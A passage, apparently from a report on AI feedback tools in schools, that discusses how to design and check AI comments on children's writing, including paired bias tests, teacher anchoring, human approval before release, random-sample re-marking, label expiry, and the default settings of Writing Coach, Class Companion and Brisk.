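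A fixed order of feedback will suit some children badly. Writing Coach offers help with language last, but a child whose sentences are so tangled that nobody can follow her argument needs that help first. Limiting the number of comments also makes each one matter more. If a child gets ten suggestions and one is wrong, she still has nine good ones, but if she gets only one and it is wrong, she has no good suggestions that day.

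#### Making the child respond

Feedback doesn't help a child who ignores it. The tutoring company in Zhang and colleagues' study found that pupils often didn't revise their work after hearing from a tutor, and few students in the Colleague AI trial resubmitted anything. To address this, a product can require a revision before it shows the next comment, as Writing Coach does.

Children can mark an AI comment as resolved without acting on it. Writing Coach's report counts resolved comments, but Khan Academy's *How do I track student progress on a writing coach assignment?* warns teachers that the count doesn't show whether the student acted on them. To find out, a teacher has to compare the two drafts.

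A required revision also puts pressure on a child to follow bad advice. If the software marks her correct capital letters as errors, she can only move on by making them wrong or pretending to have fixed them. Letting her dispute the comment is better. In Boost, a tool from the American company Brisk Teaching, students can agree with a comment and explain what they did about it, or disagree and explain why, and the teacher sees the reply. A child can write "I didn't change it because Biscuit is his name" in ten seconds, and the teacher can then see that the software was wrong. But some children will agree with everything because that is quicker, and nobody appears to have measured how often children dispute comments that are wrong.

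#### Screening comments automatically

Developers can also use a second program to check comments before a child sees them. Learning Commons offers five such yes-or-no checks. They cover whether a comment responds to what the student wrote, is right about whether she needs to revise, asks for a manageable amount, leaves the thinking to her and has a suitable tone. The Center for Assessment (2025), an American nonprofit, has published ten criteria that people can use to check feedback themselves, because feedback can look good without being accurate or giving a student anything to do.

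Learning Commons has validated its checks only for grades 6 to 12, and only on short answers in which a student completes a sentence after "because". It has not validated them on work like a nine-year-old's story, which is a very different kind of text. The checking program can also miss the same problems as the program that generates the feedback, so a clean result doesn't replace a teacher's own reading.

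### What the software is told

Leaving learner descriptions out of the prompt removes the most direct cause of the stereotyped comments that Tan, Phalen and Demszky found. The supplier should send only the essay, the task and the rubric, unless the teacher has a reason to add something from the child's record. The essay itself will still contain clues about the child.

#### How to run a paired test

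A paired test can show whether a description still changes the feedback. The tester takes the following steps:

1. Collect a few hundred essays like those the school's pupils write.
2. Get a comment on each essay using the plain prompt.
3. Get another comment on each essay after adding one sentence about the writer and changing nothing else.
4. Ask a reader who doesn't know which comment is which to pick, for each essay, the one that asks for more thinking.
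5. Count how often the reader picked each version.

If the description makes no difference, each version should win about half the time. Suppose instead that a careful reader would prefer the plain version for 60% of all essays. A test with 30 essays would produce a statistically significant result less than one time in five, compared with more than nine times in ten for a test with 300. So a school that tries a handful of essays and sees nothing odd has learned very little about whether the description matters.

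The tester should also try the opposite description, as *Marked Pedagogies* did. Otherwise, she can't tell whether the software is reacting to this particular description or to any description. To test whether the software reacts to clues in the essay itself, she can swap its gendered words, as Du and colleagues did.

Researchers have used paired tests mainly on language models themselves, but Common Sense Media's test of behaviour plans showed that these tests also work on finished school products.

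A reader who spends a minute on each pair needs five hours to read 300 pairs for one description, which is feasible for a district or a supplier but not for a teacher. The supplier needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt. Even then, a paired test finds only the differences somebody thought to look for. It can also miss harm that cancels out on average, for instance if a description leads to harder questions for strong writers and easier ones for weak writers.

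*Teacher Biases and AI*, the planned experiment with 3,000 teachers, uses the same method to test people, putting different pupils' names on identical work. Some of the teachers will have AI help, so the experiment could show whether the software adds to teachers' own bias or reduces it.

### What the teacher does

Schools can organise a teacher's checking in several ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

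| What the teacher does | Have researchers tried it with teachers? |
|---|---|
| Scores the work before seeing the software's score | Apparently not; the idea comes from research on how people use advice, including in medicine |
| Approves each comment before the child gets it | Yes, with maths tutors and university teaching assistants |
| Reads a random sample as well as the flagged cases | Not as a classroom routine; testing agencies and researchers do it |
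| Records each change and the reason for it | Trials and products do it, but nobody seems to have tested whether it improves feedback |

#### Judging first

When people see a number before making their own estimate, their estimate tends to be too close to it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it may partly explain why the Greek teachers corrected wrong scores only halfway. Teachers can avoid it by writing down their own score before they see the AI's.

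Researchers in other fields measure how far people then move. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, describes the usual set-up, in which a person makes a judgement, receives advice and makes a final judgement. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final score − first score) ÷ (software's score − first score)

If a teacher gives an essay 8, sees that the software gave it 5 and settles on 7, the weight she gave the software's score is (7 − 8) ÷ (5 − 8), or one third. A weight of 0 means she ignored the software and 1 means she adopted its score. A high weight is a problem only when the software is wrong, so a school would need some essays with agreed scores to interpret the weight.

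A teacher who judges the work before seeing the AI's feedback can still be swayed by it. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes that people sometimes abandon a correct first judgement after seeing wrong advice. The record would then at least show both scores, and a colleague could ask about the difference.

The tools and trials so far have not used this design. FeedbackWriter, the tool tested in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, shows its own judgement before the marker has recorded one. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, registered an experiment with three groups of teachers, who receive no AI grade, an AI grade, or an AI grade with a reason. No group scores the work before seeing the AI's grade. Megalokonomou told Monash University that the value of oversight "tends to get assumed instead of being tested", and the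 team plans to study low-cost ways of changing how teachers use AI.

Judging essays first uses up much of the time AI was meant to save, so a teacher might do it for only a few from each set.

#### Approving before release

The best evidence on human approval of AI feedback comes from maths tutoring. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and Eedi, a British maths platform, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When a pupil in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform randomly connected them to either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching. One of 17 expert tutors read each message LearnLM drafted and could send, edit or replace it.

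Pupils with supervised LearnLM corrected their mistake 93.0% of the time, compared with 91.2% for those with a human tutor alone and 65.4% for those who got a ready-made hint. On the first question of the next topic, 66.2% of the LearnLM group and 60.7% of the human-tutor group answered correctly. The true size of that second difference could be from 1.4 points in favour of the human tutors to 12.4 points in favour of LearnLM.

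The tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged. Most of their edits were unrelated to accuracy. About 44% adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on, and about 20% adjusted the tone. One tutor liked to greet a pupil she had already helped, which LearnLM couldn't do because its prompt included nothing about earlier sessions. A teacher would make these kinds of changes to the comment about Biscuit, and an automatic error check would miss them.

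Google and Eedi report only five factual errors, or 0.1% of the drafts. However, the tutors found these when they went back over the messages they had changed, so the count leaves out any errors they missed when approving a message. No pupils got LearnLM's messages unchecked, so the trial can't show how much difference the tutors' checks made.

Approval works well in a live chat, where the tutor is already there and each message is short. With 120 essays, a tired teacher can end up approving the feedback without checking it.

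#### Reading a random sample

Flags direct a teacher to scores the software gave with low confidence, so she also needs a way to find wrong scores it gave with high confidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 40 of the 750 unchecked scores were wrong. Someone who reads 50 of those 750 essays at random has about a 94% chance of finding at least one wrong score.

Researchers who use AI to mark work routinely re-mark a sample by hand. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5-mini scored participants' answers. The researchers scored a random sample by hand using the same rubric, and repeated the AI scoring to see how stable it was. State testing agencies also re-mark samples, but few teachers do so in class.

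A teacher could start with five essays from each set, chosen by random number rather than by her guess about who might need checking. If she scores them before looking at the software's scores, she also gets the benefit of judging first. After ten sets, she has checked 50 essays.

If a reviewer finds no errors in a sample of 50 essays, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. A rarer fault that affects one essay in 500, roughly the scale of the one in Massachusetts, has only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample that size.

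#### Recording overrides

Teachers' reasons for changing AI scores are worth keeping because together they can reveal patterns that one essay can't, such as ten overrides in a month for dialogue that the software marked as broken grammar. In Class Companion, an American tool that gives students feedback on written answers, the teacher sets the final score and writes why the student deserved it, according to Class Companion's *How do I adjust or overrule scores?*

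The record contains only the errors she noticed, and it can change how she behaves. She will make fewer overrides if her school treats them as a sign that she is difficult, and she may change correct scores if it treats overrides as proof of diligence.

### What the system keeps

#### A range beside the label

A label such as "Developing" looks more certain than the score it is based on. If the cut score for "Proficient" is 50 and the standard error is 4 points, a child who scores 48 could easily be Proficient, so the screen should read "Developing, may be Proficient".

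Software can also score an essay several times and show how much the scores vary. The variation is noticeable enough that Class Companion's *Assignments* lists a help page on why the same answer sometimes gets different scores. But repeated scoring can't reveal systematic error.

People may ignore the range. The Massachusetts reports with the "Advanced" label included one, and the label still seemed to affect who went to college. A safer design shows no label when the range crosses a cut score and asks for another piece of work.

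#### Labels that expire

Children change faster than their records are updated, so each label can have an expiry date, after which it disappears from the teacher's screen unless newer work supports it. A reading level might last half a term and an "at risk" label until the end of the school year. Nobody seems to have tested expiry dates in schools, but research on teachers' expectations suggests that clearing old labels would matter most in September, before teachers know their new pupils.

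Writing Coach has a label that works against formative feedback. According to Khan Academy's *How does the originality flag work?*, a student gets a "questionable" flag if she pastes more than ten words from elsewhere into the box for her thesis or her reasoning. Two questionable flags become a "critical" flag. A child could therefore get a critical flag for pasting two twelve-word quotations from the class novel into her reasoning, or for writing her essay in Microsoft Word and pasting it in.

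The flag remains even if the child deletes the text, and the software doesn't tell her about it. Khan Academy says on its page that the flag "does not impact the student experience in any way", which is true only until her teacher reads the report. A fairer version would show the child the flag, let her explain it, and delete it once the teacher is satisfied.

When labels expire, a new teacher may spend weeks finding out what the old one knew, and a child could lose extra lessons that depended on a label. Labels tied to extra help should therefore have a review date, when a person decides whether to renew them. Expiry also doesn't remove copies, such as a label that somebody has pasted into a spreadsheet.

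#### Practice that stays practice

Children take fewer risks in a draft if its score will count toward their final grade. Schools can leave drafts out of that grade, but teachers then have less evidence to base it on and may have to set another task.

Class Companion keeps a student's highest score unless the teacher changes it, so a bad attempt can't lower it. But if scores vary by chance, the highest of several is too high on average. If repeated scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of one point, a student who submits it three times unchanged will end up, on average, about 0.85 points above its mean score.

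Old scores can also influence new ones. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested AI markers that rated answers from 0 to 5. Some prompts included a low score that the researchers had picked at random but presented as left over from an earlier round. The markers' new scores were not independent of it. Those prompts also gave the number of the attempt, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the score itself. Still, a product that puts a child's past marks into the prompt could keep her marks low after she has improved. Sending only the new essay avoids this.

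#### A way past the gate

If a program keeps a child from harder work, the teacher should be able to lift the limit on the same screen that shows it, and the program should record the change. Guided revision also imposes small limits. In Writing Coach, a student can submit her first draft for feedback only once, and after she moves on to revision she can't go back and start over. If she realises at the evidence stage that she believes the opposite of her thesis, she has to change the old essay sentence by sentence. A "start again" button would be easy to add, though some children would use it to avoid a difficult comment.

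### Where the designs conflict

Approval slows feedback down. If the boy hears about his burglar waves a week later, he may no longer care what Biscuit did. Zhang and colleagues found that tutors' workload also delayed feedback at the tutoring company. One compromise is to require approval only for feedback that could do the most damage, such as scores, labels and comments on personal writing, and to let the software comment directly on routine matters in a draft. The specialists in that study thought AI was best suited to a quick first pass over structure and surface errors. But the false complaint about capital letters concerned a surface error, so children need to know that they may disagree with the software.

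When scores are hidden, a child's need for help can go unnoticed. The teacher therefore needs to see the scores even if the child does not. For essays she marks first, she should see them only after making her own judgement. The school should also set dates for telling families plainly where their child stands, so that this doesn't depend on someone remembering.

If a district stops its software from using disability records, a boy with dyslexia may lose the audio version of the comments on his work. Keeping such help separate from the prompt avoids this, because a program can read a comment aloud without giving the language model any information about the listener. Class Companion offers narration, dictation and translation unless the teacher turns them off, so a child doesn't need a label to get them. But the switch applies to all students, so a teacher who turns off dictation to see how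 well her class can spell may also take it away from a student who can't manage without it.

If an accommodation does have to reach the language model, such as shorter sentences, the teacher can ask for it without naming the condition.

### What three products do by default

Many of these choices are made through settings, and busy teachers tend not to change them. The table, based on the companies' own documentation, compares Writing Coach and Class Companion with Brisk Teaching's "Targeted" feedback tool, which puts comments into a student's Google document.

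| | Writing Coach | Class Companion | Brisk "Targeted" feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees a comment first | The child | The child or the teacher, depending on the settings | The teacher |
| Score | None in the steps the child follows | Shown unless the teacher hides it | None described |
| Amount at once | One category at a time | Feedback on each part of the rubric | Whatever the teacher saves |
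| What the child does next | Revises before moving on | Can resubmit if the teacher allows it | Up to the teacher |
| How the child can object | Can ask the chatbot questions | Can dispute the score with the teacher | Not described |

Brisk's tool has the safest default for accuracy because students can't see a comment until the teacher has reviewed it and clicked to save it. Writing Coach does the most to make children revise, but they see any wrong comments before an adult does.

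Class Companion leaves most of the decisions to the teacher. She can release comments after each question, after the assignment closes or when she chooses, with or without a score, according to Panorama Education's *How to complete assignments in Class Companion (for students)*. Class Companion's *How do I create an assignment?* shows that students get the score with the comments unless she selects the option to hide it. If she holds results back to check them, the software doesn't notify students when she releases them, so the comments may go unread unless she tells the students herself.

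Class Companion's dispute button is the best feature of the three for a child who thinks the software is wrong. She picks the score she thinks she deserves, gives her reason and sends both to her teacher. The button works better for a confident child than for one who assumes the computer is right.

Other large products put the teacher between the AI and the student. In Google Classroom, an administrator has to turn the feature on, and the teacher can then edit Gemini's draft before sharing it, according to Google's *Give feedback on assignments*. Writable's *How do I manage AI controls in my district* says that teachers always review AI comments before students get them. A supplier can require a teacher to approve each comment, but this doesn't guarantee that she has read the essay.
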